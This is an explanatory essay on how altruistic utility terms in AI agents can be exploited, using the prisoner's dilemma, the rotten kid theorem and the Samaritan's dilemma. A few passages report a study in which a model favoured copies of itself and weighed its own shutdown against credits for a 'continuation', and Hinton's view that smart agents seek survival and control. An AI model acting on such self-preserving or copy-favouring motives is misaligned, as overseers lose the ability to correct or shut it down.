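# Risks of building other-regarding utility terms into AI agents

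## What an other-regarding term is and what it means to exploit one

An other-regarding term is a part of an agent's objective that rises with another party's payoff. Economists have used such terms for decades to model altruism, for example by including a child's consumption in a parent's utility, or strangers' welfare in a donor's. Developers choose or shape the objectives of AI agents, which are programs that act for a person or organisation (the principal), so they can add similar terms. A company's purchasing agent, for example, could give some weight to suppliers' profits as well as to the company's own savings.

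An other-regarding term changes the agent's behaviour by design, but it can also change the behaviour of everyone who knows about it. A supplier that expects the purchasing agent to give weight to supplier profits has a reason to exaggerate its costs and less reason to cut them. Another party exploits the term by using the agent's concern to gain at the expense of the agent or its principal. A term backfires when the outcome is worse, by some stated measure, than the same agent would have reached without it. Much of the argument over whether altruism backfires comes from people using different measures.

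### The formula and its variants

For two parties the standard form is

utility = own payoff + λ × other's payoff

Both payoffs are material (money, points or task success) and exclude any concern the parties have for each other. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the agent values one unit of the other's payoff relative to one unit of its own. At 0 the agent is selfish, at 1 it values both equally, and below 0 it will give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's. Here, any agent with a positive λ counts as an altruist, whatever it feels. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer λ from agents' behaviour, and they point out that behavioural economists, psychologists and researchers in multi-agent learning all model altruism in this linear way. With more than two parties, they multiply λ by the average of the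 others' rewards, so an agent gives less weight to each of them as the group grows.

The main variants are these:

- Concern for utilities: the agent values the other's whole utility, including any concern the other has in return. If two agents do this with the same λ below 1, each one's utility works out as (own payoff + λ × other's payoff) / (1 − λ²), which ranks outcomes exactly as the basic form does.
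- Dislike of inequality: the agent loses utility when payoffs diverge. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) describe a version that penalises agents for earning less than the average, which gives them a motive to punish whoever is ahead, so this term can work against another party as well as for it.
- Concern for a group average: the agent maximises a mix of its own payoff and the mean payoff of the whole group, itself included.

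Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, showed that the group-average formula and three other linear formulas in the literature are equivalent once one converts the parameter. A formula for dislike of inequality is not equivalent to these.

### The prisoner's dilemma with an altruist in it

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual test case. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or defect. In the benefit-and-cost version, cooperating costs the player 1 and gives the other player 3; defecting does nothing. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

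| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A selfish player defects, because defecting raises its payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. Two selfish players therefore get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

If the agent has a positive λ, cooperating changes its utility by −1 + 3λ, because it lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. This change is positive whenever λ exceeds 1/3. The difficulty is that it doesn't depend on the other player's move. An agent with λ = 1/2 cooperates as readily with a partner who has defected a thousand times in a row as with one who cooperates. In each round against the constant defector, the agent loses 1 and the defector gains 3. Evidence that the defector will never change gives the agent no reason to stop, because cooperating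 still raises its utility by 1/2 each round.

Different papers express the threshold of 1/3 as different numbers. Apt and Schäfer ask what fraction of total welfare must be added to each player's payoff to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which no player gains by deviating alone. Their formula for n players with benefit b and cost c is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which here gives 1/2. Willis and colleagues let the players give each other a share of their rewards and find that cooperation becomes each player's best move, whatever the other does, once each keeps less than 3/4. All three figures express the same amount of concern, so weights from different papers need to be converted before they can be compared.

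Unlike altruism, the scheme that Willis and colleagues propose has both players agree to share rewards, and the rewards actually change hands. This matters for exploitation because a cooperator who meets a defector receives part of the defector's reward. At the threshold, the cooperator ends at 0 (three quarters of −1 plus a quarter of 3) and the defector ends at 2. An altruist with a one-sided λ receives no such share. More generally, Willis and colleagues object that self-interested, independent agents may have no good reason to adopt built-in prosocial motives.

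### Three yardsticks

We can compare mutual defection, where two selfish players would have ended up, with the outcome where the altruist cooperates and the other player defects.

Measured by the principal's payoff, the term has backfired, giving −1 instead of 0. A human altruist might get some satisfaction from giving the money, but an AI agent's principal loses the 1 and gets none of the utility that the term adds, so the principal's payoff is the measure that matters for most commercial purposes. Some current tests also rely on this measure. The cooperativeness scale in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) runs from mild accommodation to "self-sacrificing martyrdom", and each step up requires the agent to give up more of its stated objective. However, altruism can also benefit the altruist. In the traffic-routing games of *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic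 Players* (2011), a single player who took others' delays into account ended up much better off itself.

When the defector exploits the altruist, total welfare still rises, because the two payoffs sum to 2 rather than 0. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. An agent with λ of 1 or less helps only when λ × benefit exceeds its own loss, so the benefit must also exceed the loss, and its direct help can never reduce the total. Total welfare can fall only if the agent's concern changes what someone else does. Suppose the other party could get the benefit of 3 by its own effort, at a loss of 0.5. Next to a selfish agent, it does so, and the total is 2.5. Next to an altruist, it can wait for the agent to supply the 3 at a loss of 1, which makes the total 2. The other party gains 0.5 by waiting, and the agent loses 1.

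Theory gives mixed answers on how often this happens. Apt and Schäfer prove that if some level of concern makes the best outcome an equilibrium, any higher level does too, but their result covers only the best equilibrium. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies the worst. Its bound on the possible loss grows with altruism in cost-sharing games and in congestion games, where players share roads or links that slow with use. In another class of games altruism doesn't change the bound, and in one restricted kind of congestion game a similar bound shrinks. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) shows that when altruists and selfish agents mix, altruists can lower total welfare only if there are enough of them and welfare is a convex function of the population's mix of strategies. In some games, concern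 short of weighting everyone equally never makes the best outcome an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer include among these the tragedy of the commons, where users deplete a shared resource.

Exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma fails the strictest test, which is whether everyone ends up worse off, because the defector does not. It also falls outside a common definition of cooperation failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" for any outcome, among parties with partly opposed interests, that could be improved for someone without hurting anyone else. Mutual defection meets this definition, but the altruist's loss of 1 does not, because every alternative that helps the altruist leaves the defector worse off. A search for conflict in this sense would therefore miss exploitation.

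An other-regarding term leaves everyone worse off only under certain conditions. If the altruist responds to every move at least as generously as a selfish agent would, a lone counterparty cannot lose, because it can always act as it would have with the selfish agent. For everyone to lose, either the term must remove something the counterparty also valued, such as a credible threat that held a bargain together or the principal's willingness to deploy the agent, or there must be several recipients who draw on the same help and get in each other's way.

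### Weights, rules and trained dispositions

A single round of cooperation doesn't show why an agent cooperated. An agent that puts a weight of λ = 1/2 on the other player's payoff will give up 1 so that the other gains 3, and so will an agent instructed always to cooperate. If cooperating means giving up 2 instead, the weighted agent stops, because cooperating is now worth −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 to it, while the rule-follower continues. The weight therefore gives some protection that a rule lacks. At λ = 1/2, no one can take 1 from the agent unless they gain at least 2 or persuade it that they will. A rule doesn't require any such gain, although a narrow rule may expose the agent to very little loss.

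Language models mostly have no explicit weight on others' utility. Training leaves them with a disposition that resembles one in some settings, though sometimes only loosely. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put three current models in a simulated economy where each had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep. They estimated the rate at which each model traded its own credits against another model's, a rough empirical counterpart of λ. One of them, GPT Sol 5.6, valued the other model's credits as highly as its own when the prompt called that model its "continuation" or its "fork". Yet it would often accept shutdown to win 10,000 extra credits for a continuation and almost never for a fork, although the two descriptions differed only in that word. When the prompt presented the exercise as a repeated evaluation scored on average credits, most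 of its generosity disappeared.

A fixed λ would not change when only a noun changed. Perrault and Wilder accept that current models' dispositions are not very "sticky", and they expect developers to make later ones more durable. They also warn that generous acts do not always show concern. An agent may help another because it values the other's success, because it expects a return, or because it shares the other's goals. These motives lead to different behavior when interests conflict. An agent that helps its copies out of concern should keep helping when a copy's reward is opposed to its own, but one that helps because copies share its goals should stop.

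Developers have roughly one method for building each kind of altruist. In reward shaping, they add a term, such as a share of the group's mean reward, to the reward on which a learning agent trains. This is the closest they come to setting λ directly, but training produces a policy that scored well under the term, and that policy may not act on the same weight in a new setting. Explicit constraints, such as an instruction to grant every refund request under some amount, give the agent a rule. Character training, in which developers train a language model towards traits like warmth or consideration, gives it a disposition whose implied weight nobody has chosen.

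### The case for building concern in

The basic argument is older than modern AI. Apt and Schäfer quote the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who wrote in 1984 that an excellent way to promote cooperation is to teach people "to care about the welfare of others". This works in the prisoner's dilemma when both agents care about each other's welfare. Two agents with λ above 1/3 get 2 each without a contract, reputation or enforcement.

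Hammond and colleagues apply this idea to AI. Most of their proposals for avoiding conflict concern cooperative capabilities, such as agents' ability to make credible commitments, inspect one another, and pay one another to behave well. They add that "we may also wish to imbue AI agents with cooperative 'dispositions'", which concern what agents are inclined to do. Their examples include inequity aversion, which improved cooperation among simulated learners, and caring more about future rewards, though a perfectly selfish agent can also be patient in this way. The distinction matters here because a selfish agent uses a capability only when it benefits from doing so. For example, the contract that Willis and colleagues describe gets two selfish players a payoff of 2 each without giving either one a concern for others that outsiders could exploit.

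Hammond and colleagues note that changing agents' objectives will probably not help where self-interested companies build the agents independently. They think it may be more feasible to change training data and methods to reduce traits that contribute to conflict, such as vengefulness or a bias towards seeing every interaction as zero-sum. This is a weaker proposal than giving agents a positive λ, and it leaves much less to exploit.

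Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, proposed something far stronger at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, which was to give AI models "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his reasoning that any smart agent will soon acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, so humans cannot count on dominating it. In an interview published in full in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton said that the only known case of a much less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a baby controlling a mother". He wants developers to build the mother so that "it cares more about us than it does about itself". In his view, such a system could rewrite its own code to drop the concern but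 would not want to, for the same reason that most mothers would refuse to have their instincts switched off.

Hinton told the Las Vegas audience that it was unclear how to do this technically. When he made the case again in Tenerife in October 2026, he also questioned whether the protective drive would last in systems able to change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Others at the Las Vegas conference disagreed with the aim itself. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calling it "the wrong way to frame it" and asking for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs an alignment startup, preferred collaborative relationships between people and AI to instilled values.

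In the formula, an agent that cares more about others than about itself has a λ above 1, and the guarantee about direct help no longer holds. At λ = 2, an agent will give up 3 to give someone 2, so total welfare falls by 1 even if nobody else changes their behaviour. Hinton might well accept that loss for human survival. The mechanism is more awkward, because a baby controls its mother by crying, and Hinton wants humanity to have the same hold over a superintelligence. A purchasing agent with the same instinct towards everyone it deals with would give its suppliers that hold over its principal's money.

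## The rotten kid theorem: when an altruist's gifts discipline selfish partners

The altruist in the prisoner's dilemma helps a constant defector as much as a cooperator, so the defector loses nothing by defecting. But when an altruist divides up money, a partner who destroys some of it leaves less to divide. In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) applied this idea to a family whose "head" cares enough about the other members to give them money. He concluded that the others will act in the interest of the whole family however selfish they are, and he called this the "rotten kid" theorem.

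### The argument in steps

Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, sets the argument out as a game with two stages. In the first stage, every member of the family chooses an action, which can change that member's own income and everyone else's. In the second, the head sees the resulting incomes and makes gifts. The family consumes only one good, so we can treat it as money, and each selfish member (a "kid", although it could also be a spouse) cares only about how much of it he ends up with. The reasoning is then short:

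1. The head decides how to divide the family's total income and gives each kid the difference between his share and what he earned. A kid's final consumption therefore depends on the total, whoever earned it.
2. When the total rises, the head wants every member to have more. Economists say that each kid's consumption is a "normal good" for the head.
3. A kid therefore ends up with more only if the total rises, so he picks whichever action makes the total largest.

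Suppose a parent has 100, her kid has 10, and she likes to equalise consumption. She gives him 45 and both consume 55. Suppose the kid can then do something that gains him 5 and costs her 20. If he does it, the incomes become 80 and 15, the total falls to 95, and she gives him only 32.5, which leaves each with 47.5. He would gain 5 directly but lose 12.5 in gifts, so he refrains. For the same reason, he would give up 5 to earn her 20, because the total would rise to 125 and his share to 62.5.

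The argument also covers how kids treat each other. If a parent with 100 has two kids with 10 each, all three consume 40. A kid who gives up 5 so that his sister earns 11 more raises the total to 126 and everyone's consumption to 42, so he gains 2 even though he cares nothing for his sister. Becker writes that "the amount of 'love' required in a family is economized", because one loving member is enough to make all the others behave as if they loved each other.

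The parent isn't punishing anyone when she adjusts her gifts. In *The Economics of Altruism*, Friedman points out that the parent doesn't need to know who caused a loss, and that she would adjust her gifts in the same way if the weather had caused it. His rotten kid would enjoy kicking his little sister. The parent's gifts can deter him even if she wouldn't see the kick, as long as she notices how happy each child is.

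The altruistic parent also doesn't need to promise anything in advance, as Bergstrom stressed in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), because she will want to reward the kid once he has behaved well. This is her real advantage over a selfish parent, who could promise a reward but would have no reason to pay it afterwards, as a clever kid would know.

### Who has the last word

All of this assumes that the parent acts after the kid. If she hands over the 45 first, both hold 55, and the kid can then take his 5 at her expense without losing any of the gift, leaving him with 60 and her with 35.

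Hirshleifer (1977), in *Shakespeare vs. Becker on Altruism*, raised this objection using *King Lear*, in which a father gives his kingdom to his daughters and then depends on their goodwill. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, credits Hirshleifer with being the first to notice that the theorem depends on the order of moves, which Becker had not discussed. (Dijkstra also works out in general which order suits the altruist, since in some games it is better to move first.)

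A parent who foresees that the kid will take the 5 can give him 32.5 instead of 45, so that both end with 47.5. This protects her from the worst outcome, but each still ends up with 7.5 less than if she could have waited. The kid would promise to behave in return for the larger gift, but she has no reason to believe him.

Collins (2013), in *Altruists and the knowledge problem*, summarises the exchange that followed Becker's work. In ordinary families the kid usually gets to act last because he is younger, and parents need devices such as wills to regain the last move. Becker had already made a similar point in 1974, suggesting that parents might save much of their giving for a bequest so that their children behave well at least while the parents are alive, much as a large pension discourages employees from acting against their employer.

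### When the gift is too small

Moving last doesn't help a parent discipline her kid if she has no gift left to withhold. Suppose she has 12 and the kid has 10, so she gives him 1 and both consume 11. An act that gains him 5 and costs her 6 leaves her with 6 and him with 15. She would like each of them to have 10.5, but she can't take money from him. He ends with 15 instead of 11, so he acts. In the richer family, the same act would have cut the kid's consumption from 55 to 54.5, so he would have refrained.

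The theorem therefore applies only while the parent is making an operative transfer, meaning a gift she could still raise or cut. A kid can always keep his own income, so the most he can lose by misbehaving is the gift. He will do anything that gains him more than the gift he would otherwise receive, however much it harms her, but he won't do something that gains him less than the gift and reduces their total income. For example, a gift of 45 deters any wasteful act worth less than 45 to him, while a gift of 1 deters almost none.

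This favors large gifts, but they cost the parent money. In the original example, the theorem holds and the parent consumes 55. A selfish parent would have given nothing, the kid would have taken his 5, and she would have kept 80. Her altruism therefore leaves her 25 worse off materially, even though the kid behaved well. Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, uses the same measure when asking whether benevolent people could survive in competition with selfish ones.

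In a reply to Becker that Collins also summarises, the economist Gordon Tullock worked out when this happens. The gift must be larger than what the selfish party would gain by misbehaving, so that he refrains, and smaller than the harm the altruist avoids, so that his restraint is worth the money. Here the harm is 20, the gift is 45 and the gain is 5, so the parent is overpaying.

A less generous parent can do better. To see how much less generous, we need a formula, and the standard linear one won't do. With λ below 1, a unit that she gives away always costs her more utility than it brings, so she would never make a gift of money at all. For her to give some money and then stop, an extra unit must matter less to a person the more that person already has. A common way to write this is

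utility = log(parent's consumption) + λ × log(kid's consumption)

With this formula the parent wants the kid to have a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the total. The case of λ = 1 is the parent who equalises. Applied to the family with 100 and 10, and the act that gains the kid 5 and costs the parent 20, it gives these results:

| λ | Does the kid act? | Parent ends with | Kid ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
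| 0 (selfish) | yes | 80 | 15 |
| 0.15 | yes | 80 | 15 |
| 0.25 | no | 88 | 22 |
| 0.5 | no | 73.3 | 36.7 |
| 1 | no | 55 | 55 |

The parent gains materially only if λ is between about 0.16 and 0.375. Below this range, the gift would be worth less than the 5 the kid can take, so he takes the 5. Above it, she spends more on gifts than the 20 she saves. At λ = 0.25, both do better than if she were selfish. This is the strongest argument for building such a term into an agent that works for somebody else.

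However, the right range depends on the harm the other party could do, which a designer may not know in advance. Collins notes that Tullock's condition describes only one of six possible orderings of harm, gift and gain, and that in the two most common orderings the altruist faces little or no harm. In those cases the gift may still be worth making for the recipient's sake, but the altruist gets nothing in return.

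### Partners who want something besides money

So far we have assumed that the kid cares only about money. Most people also care about leisure, comfort and other things that their actions affect directly, and the theorem then needs a condition called transferable utility. Utility is transferable if moving a unit of money from one person to another always lowers the first person's utility by as much as it raises the second person's, whatever anyone has done beforehand. People's actions can then change the total utility, but not the rate at which the head can transfer it between people.

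Bergstrom showed in 1989 that the theorem requires this kind of transferability, and he found which utility functions provide it. Each kid's utility must have the form

utility of kid i = A(a) × xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)

Here xᵢ is the kid's consumption and a is the list of everyone's actions. B can differ between kids, but A has to be the same for all of them. Total utility is then A(a) times the family's total money, plus the sum of the B terms. It doesn't depend on how the head divides the money, so it takes the place of total income in the original argument, and each kid does best by making it as large as possible.

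The condition can hold for some kids who dislike work. Suppose that a parent has 100 and her kid can earn 10, but the effort bothers him as much as losing 6 in money. His utility is x − 6 if he works and x if he doesn't, which fits the form with A = 1. If the parent equalises utilities, she compensates him for the effort. He ends with 58 in money, worth 52 to him after the effort, and she keeps 52. If he stays at home, they get 50 each, so he goes to work, as the theorem predicts.

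Suppose instead that the effort doesn't bother him, but free time makes each unit he consumes worth 15% more to him. His utility is x if he works and 1.15x if he doesn't. The parent maximises the log formula with λ = 1, applied to his utility instead of his consumption, so she splits the money equally in either case. If he works, they have 110 and get 55 each. If he doesn't, they have 100 and get 50 each, but his 50 is worth 57.5 to him, so he stays at home.

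This is wasteful, because if he had worked and she had given him enough to consume 57.5, he would have been just as well off and she would have kept 52.5 instead of 50. But he knows that once he has earned the money, she has no reason to let him have more than 55.

The kid has changed the parent's trade-off. When he works, a unit of her money buys him one unit of utility, and when he is idle it buys 1.15. Dijkstra describes this as lowering the price of the kid's own payoff, so that the altruist buys more of it. If the kid works, the parent could give him up to 110 units of utility or keep up to 110 for herself. If he doesn't, she could give him up to 115 but keep at most 100. Neither set of outcomes is better throughout, so the two of them can disagree about which they prefer. They wouldn't disagree under transferable utility, because one set would always contain the other.

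Bergstrom concluded in 2005 that the theorem fails in models with only "slight concessions toward realism". Besides leisure, he lists models in which people choose between consuming now and saving for later, or a family faces an all-or-nothing choice such as whether to move house or have a child.

### Attempts to widen the theorem

Richard Cornes and Emilson Silva seemed to find a large exception in 1999. In their model, the kids contribute money to something the whole family shares, such as a garden, and the parent then redistributes the remaining money. They showed that if every kid contributes, the kids together provide exactly the amount the parent wants, even for utility functions well outside Bergstrom's form.

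Chiappori and Werning's (2002) *Comment on “Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection”* accepted the mathematics but showed that the condition is almost never satisfied. Each kid knows that the parent will even things out afterwards, so he cares only about the total spent on the garden. He contributes until that total reaches the level he likes best. If two kids like different totals, they can't both be satisfied, and the one who wants less stops contributing.

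To put numbers to one of their examples, suppose the kids have 100 between them, and each values the log of his own consumption plus a weight times the log of spending on the garden. A kid with a weight of 1 wants to spend 50 on the garden, and a kid with a weight of 0.5 wants to spend 33.3. The first kid pays for all of it, so the total is 50. A parent who cares equally about both would have chosen about 43.

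The result still holds when the kids have identical preferences and the parent treats them alike. Silva later accepted the objection. In *Optimal Timing in Rotten Kid Families*, Faria and Silva (2017) find that when the kids' preferences differ, the keenest one becomes the sole provider and in effect imposes his choices on the rest. For some of these families, Faria and Silva recommend that the parent act first, particularly if the kids have no income of their own and she controls what they consume.

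Bergstrom's form assumes that, with everyone's actions held fixed, an extra unit of money is worth as much to a rich kid as to a poor one. Gugl and Leroux (2015), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility*, allow its value to decline as a kid gets richer. The kids can then influence the parent's trade-off, but doing what she wants is still in their interest if she meets one further condition. When it becomes more expensive to raise one kid's utility, she must shift her spending towards the others. A parent meets this condition if she adds up the kids' utilities, counting each further gain to the same kid a little less. The kid who enjoys his money more on days off is still a problem, because the result also requires that one set of possible outcomes always contain the other.

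### What an altruistic agent would need

An AI purchasing agent that gives some weight to its suppliers' profits is roughly in the position of the parent. Its generosity would discipline the suppliers only if it had a substantial sum, beyond what it owed them for the goods, that it was free to give or withhold. A large budget isn't enough if contracts already commit most of it. The agent would also have to pay this sum after the suppliers had delivered, because a generous price agreed at the start of the year is like the 45 that the parent hands over too early.

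Becker's results also hold fully only if the recipient can, in effect, spend the head's help on anything. Earmarked help meets this condition while he still spends some of his own money on the same thing, because he can cut that spending and use the money elsewhere. Once the help exceeds what he would have bought for himself, the results no longer hold. An agent authorized to offer only free training or technical support could easily end up in that position.

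The theorem also requires the agent to value the recipient's welfare and not the giving itself. In a footnote, Becker considers a head who values both, perhaps because gifts bring approval. In such a family it matters again who earned what, so the first step of the argument fails. This could be a problem for agents whose training rewarded acts of helping, since their generosity may not respond to how much the recipient already has.

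The hardest requirement to meet is probably that the giver knows what the recipient really wants. Tullock doubted that a giver can know this, and he pointed to the long history of charities trying to stop people from taking advantage of them. A recipient who stops working loses a lot of income but much less utility, so a giver who looks only at the income will overcompensate him. Suppose the parent sees only money, and the kid's effort bothers him as much as losing 6. She gives him 55 when he works, which is worth 49 to him after the effort, and 50 when he doesn't. He stays at home, and the family forgoes 10 in income to save him an effort worth 6. Becker answered that he was trying to explain altruism towards relatives and close neighbours, whom people know fairly well. That is a reasonable defence of a theory of the family, but it doesn't apply to an agent that deals with strangers.

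A larger group makes hidden effort a bigger problem. Becker observed that a member who earns only a tiny part of the family's income is almost completely insured against his own misfortunes, because everyone else shares the loss. He is equally insured against losses he brings on himself. If an agent equalises payoffs between itself and 20 suppliers, a supplier that earns an extra 10 keeps less than 0.5 of it. If the agent could see the cost of each supplier's effort, it would compensate for it, and each supplier would still want to earn the 10. If it can't, a supplier will turn the opportunity down to avoid an effort cost of 0.5.

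Suppliers may suit the theorem better than children do in one respect. A company's interests are mostly financial, so it has fewer ways to shift the agent's trade-off through leisure or comfort. But a company also keeps its own accounts, so if the agent tops up low reported profits, a supplier can get more money by underreporting.

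## The Samaritan's dilemma: when help rewards neediness

An agent that tops up low profits gives suppliers a reason to hide their profits, and also a reason not to earn them at all. Honest accounts don't prevent the second problem, because they accurately show the low profits that prompt the agent to help.

The economist James Buchanan named this problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025). The Good Samaritan of the Bible helps an injured man who did nothing to cause his need. Buchanan was interested in people who know a Samaritan is coming and can decide how needy to be. He thought many social problems were symptoms of this one, and Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, quotes his suspicion that we "may be simply too compassionate for our well-being".

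### The active and passive versions

Buchanan described two forms of the dilemma, each as a game in which both parties rank four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In the active version the rankings are as follows, with the Samaritan's first:

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan doesn't help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does. A recipient who knows this works less and gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The Samaritan still helps if she moves first, because she gets 3 from helping someone who works less and only 2 from refusing someone who works more. She could get 4 only by convincing the recipient that she would refuse to help if he worked less, but carrying out that refusal would reduce her payoff from 3 to 1.

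In the passive version, the Samaritan wants to help only if the recipient isn't working. Two outcomes are then stable: the recipient works and gets no help, or he doesn't work and the Samaritan supports him. The Samaritan prefers the first and the recipient prefers the second, so each would like to commit before the other does.

In Dijkstra's account, a passive Samaritan's own payoff depends only on how much she gives, while an active Samaritan also has a direct stake in whether the recipient works. An AI purchasing agent could be in either position. If it helps a struggling supplier purely for the supplier's sake, it is a passive Samaritan. If the supplier's slackness also delays the principal's orders, the agent is closer to an active one, and deciding in advance how much to give will not be enough to protect it.

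### A worked example

Suppose that the Samaritan has 100 and the recipient has nothing, but can earn 40 by working. Their utilities are

recipient's utility = ln(his consumption) − 0.5 if he works

Samaritan's utility = ln(her consumption) + recipient's utility

The recipient dislikes working as much as he would dislike losing 39% of his consumption, so consuming 70 with a job is worth the same to him as consuming 42.5 without one.

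If the Samaritan gives last, she divides their combined money equally. A recipient who has worked gets a gift of 30, and both consume 70. A recipient who hasn't worked gets 50, and both consume 50. Consuming 70 after working is worth only as much to him as consuming 42.5 without working, so he stays idle and consumes 50.

Now suppose she commits to a gift of 30 before he decides whether to work. If he stays idle, he has to live on 30. If he works, he has 70, which is worth 42.5 to him, so he works and both consume 70. Economists call this the Samaritan's first best, the outcome she would choose if she controlled his actions as well as her own, but the recipient would prefer that she wait until he has decided.

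The table adds two other cases for comparison:

| | Does he work? | She consumes | He consumes | Her utility | His utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gives last | no | 50 | 50 | 7.82 | 3.91 |
| She commits to 30 | yes | 70 | 70 | 8.00 | 3.75 |
| She commits to 50 | yes | 50 | 90 | 7.91 | 4.00 |
| She never gives | yes | 100 | 40 | 7.79 | 3.19 |

The third row shows that idleness is wasteful even by the recipient's own standards. He gets a gift of 50 in both the first row and the third, but in the third he also works, and both of them are better off. He can't reach that outcome if she gives last, because she would see his earnings and cut the gift to 30, in effect taking back 20 of the 40 he earns.

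Becker's rotten kid also lost part of his gift when he earned more, and still did what was best for the family. The outcome differs here because effort lowers the recipient's utility by a fixed amount but doesn't change what an extra unit of money is worth to him. The Samaritan therefore has no reason to give a tired worker more than an idle man with the same consumption, so she divides the money equally and doesn't compensate him for his effort.

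Whether the Samaritan's altruism backfires depends on the measure. It lowers total consumption, because a selfish Samaritan would have faced a working recipient and a total of 140, whereas the total is 100 when an altruist gives last. By her own objective she does slightly better, getting 7.82 rather than the 7.79 she would get from never giving. The recipient is clearly better off. A principal who counts only money loses 50, or 30 if the agent can commit. In the rotten kid's family, a moderate gift could pay for itself by preventing harm to the parent. Here the recipient's idleness costs the Samaritan nothing except through her gifts, so commitment can only reduce her principal's loss.

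A smaller weight on the recipient's utility doesn't reduce the problem gradually. If we multiply that utility by λ, as before, and let the Samaritan give last, the recipient works as long as λ is below about 0.32. At λ = 0.3 he earns his 40, she sees no need to add to it, and she keeps 100. At λ = 0.35 she would give an idle recipient 26. That is less than he could earn, but he prefers it to working, so he stops. She now keeps 74, he consumes 26 instead of 40, and a small increase in concern has reduced the total by 40. (Above a λ of about 2 there is no longer any disagreement, because she cares so much about his comfort that she would also rather he stayed idle.)

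### Saving too little

Recipients can also become needy by spending too much. Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, studied pairs such as a welfare office and its client, or two units of one organisation. They showed how one party can free ride on the other's concern by presenting it with a fait accompli. This can happen even between agents that care about each other.

Lagerlöf (2002), in *Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma*, gives a simple version with two periods. The recipient has an income in the first period only and decides how much of it to save. The altruist sees what he has saved and makes a gift in the second period. Suppose that each of them starts with 100, that the recipient counts the log of his later consumption at 0.8 of the log of his earlier consumption, and that the altruist puts a weight of λ on his utility. Her best gift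 is then

gift = (80λ − his savings) / (1 + 0.8λ)

or nothing, if this is negative. At λ = 1, every unit he saves reduces the gift by 0.56. Lagerlöf calls this an implicit tax on saving, and it is heavy enough that the recipient saves nothing at all. He consumes 100 in the first period and lives on a gift of 44.4 in the second, which leaves the altruist with 55.6.

If he were sure of getting the 44.4 whatever he did, he would save about 20, and both he and the altruist would be better off. If she could fix her gift before he decided how much to save, she would do better still by setting it at 28.6. He would then save 28.6 himself, and she would keep 71.4. As in the example with work, he would be worse off than if she had waited.

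Here too, the recipient's behavior changes abruptly at a threshold. Below a weight of about 0.34, he expects no gift and saves 44. Just above it, he saves nothing and relies on a gift of 21. Lagerlöf proves that the outcome is wasteful for all weights between this threshold and an upper limit, which is 5 in this example. Above the upper limit, even the altruist is content for him to save nothing.

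Lagerlöf's main result is that an altruist can be better off not knowing how needy a recipient is. In one example, poor and rich recipients would both squander their money if she could tell them apart. If she can't, the poor one may save, because if he squandered, she would take him for the rich one and give him only a small amount. Compared with the case where she knows, his payoff falls from 3 to 2 and hers rises from 2 to 4. The rich one still squanders, and if poor recipients are at least as common as rich ones, there is also an equilibrium in which both squander. In a fuller version of the model, a very altruistic giver can lead the needier type to save too much.

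Tullock worried that givers don't know what recipients really want, but this ignorance can also help givers. However, the poor recipient can prove his need only because saving is costly and the altruist can observe it, so a supplier can't prove its need merely by reporting a bad year.

### Giving early, in kind or with conditions

Giving early would help, but it creates another problem, as Bruce and Waldman (1990) showed in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*. They extended Becker's model to two periods, so that the kid takes an action that affects the family's income and also decides how much to save. If the parent makes her gift in the second period, the kid takes the action that is best for the family, as Becker predicted, but he saves too little. If she gives everything at the start, he no longer has a reason to save too little, but she no longer has a later gift to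 keep him from enriching himself at her expense.

Early gifts have a second weakness when the relationship continues. In *A Dynamic Model of Altruistically-Motivated Transfers*, Barczyk and Kredler (2011) model two people who save, consume and make gifts indefinitely but can't make binding promises. They found no equilibrium in which a rich donor with imperfect altruism lifts a poor recipient out of poverty and both then support themselves. The recipient would squander the money and come back for more. A donor who foresees this may hold back. In the equilibrium that Barczyk and Kredler consider most realistic, she waits until the recipient has run out of money, because only then can she control how much he consumes. Because he expects her help, he spends too fast long before she gives anything. They conjecture that this waste is greatest at intermediate levels of altruism, which would fit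 the range in Lagerlöf's model.

An AI agent that deals with the same suppliers every month must therefore convince them that a one-off gift won't be repeated. Suppliers will judge this by what the agent does when one of them asks for help again, and an agent that decides afresh each month will have the same reasons to help as it did the first time.

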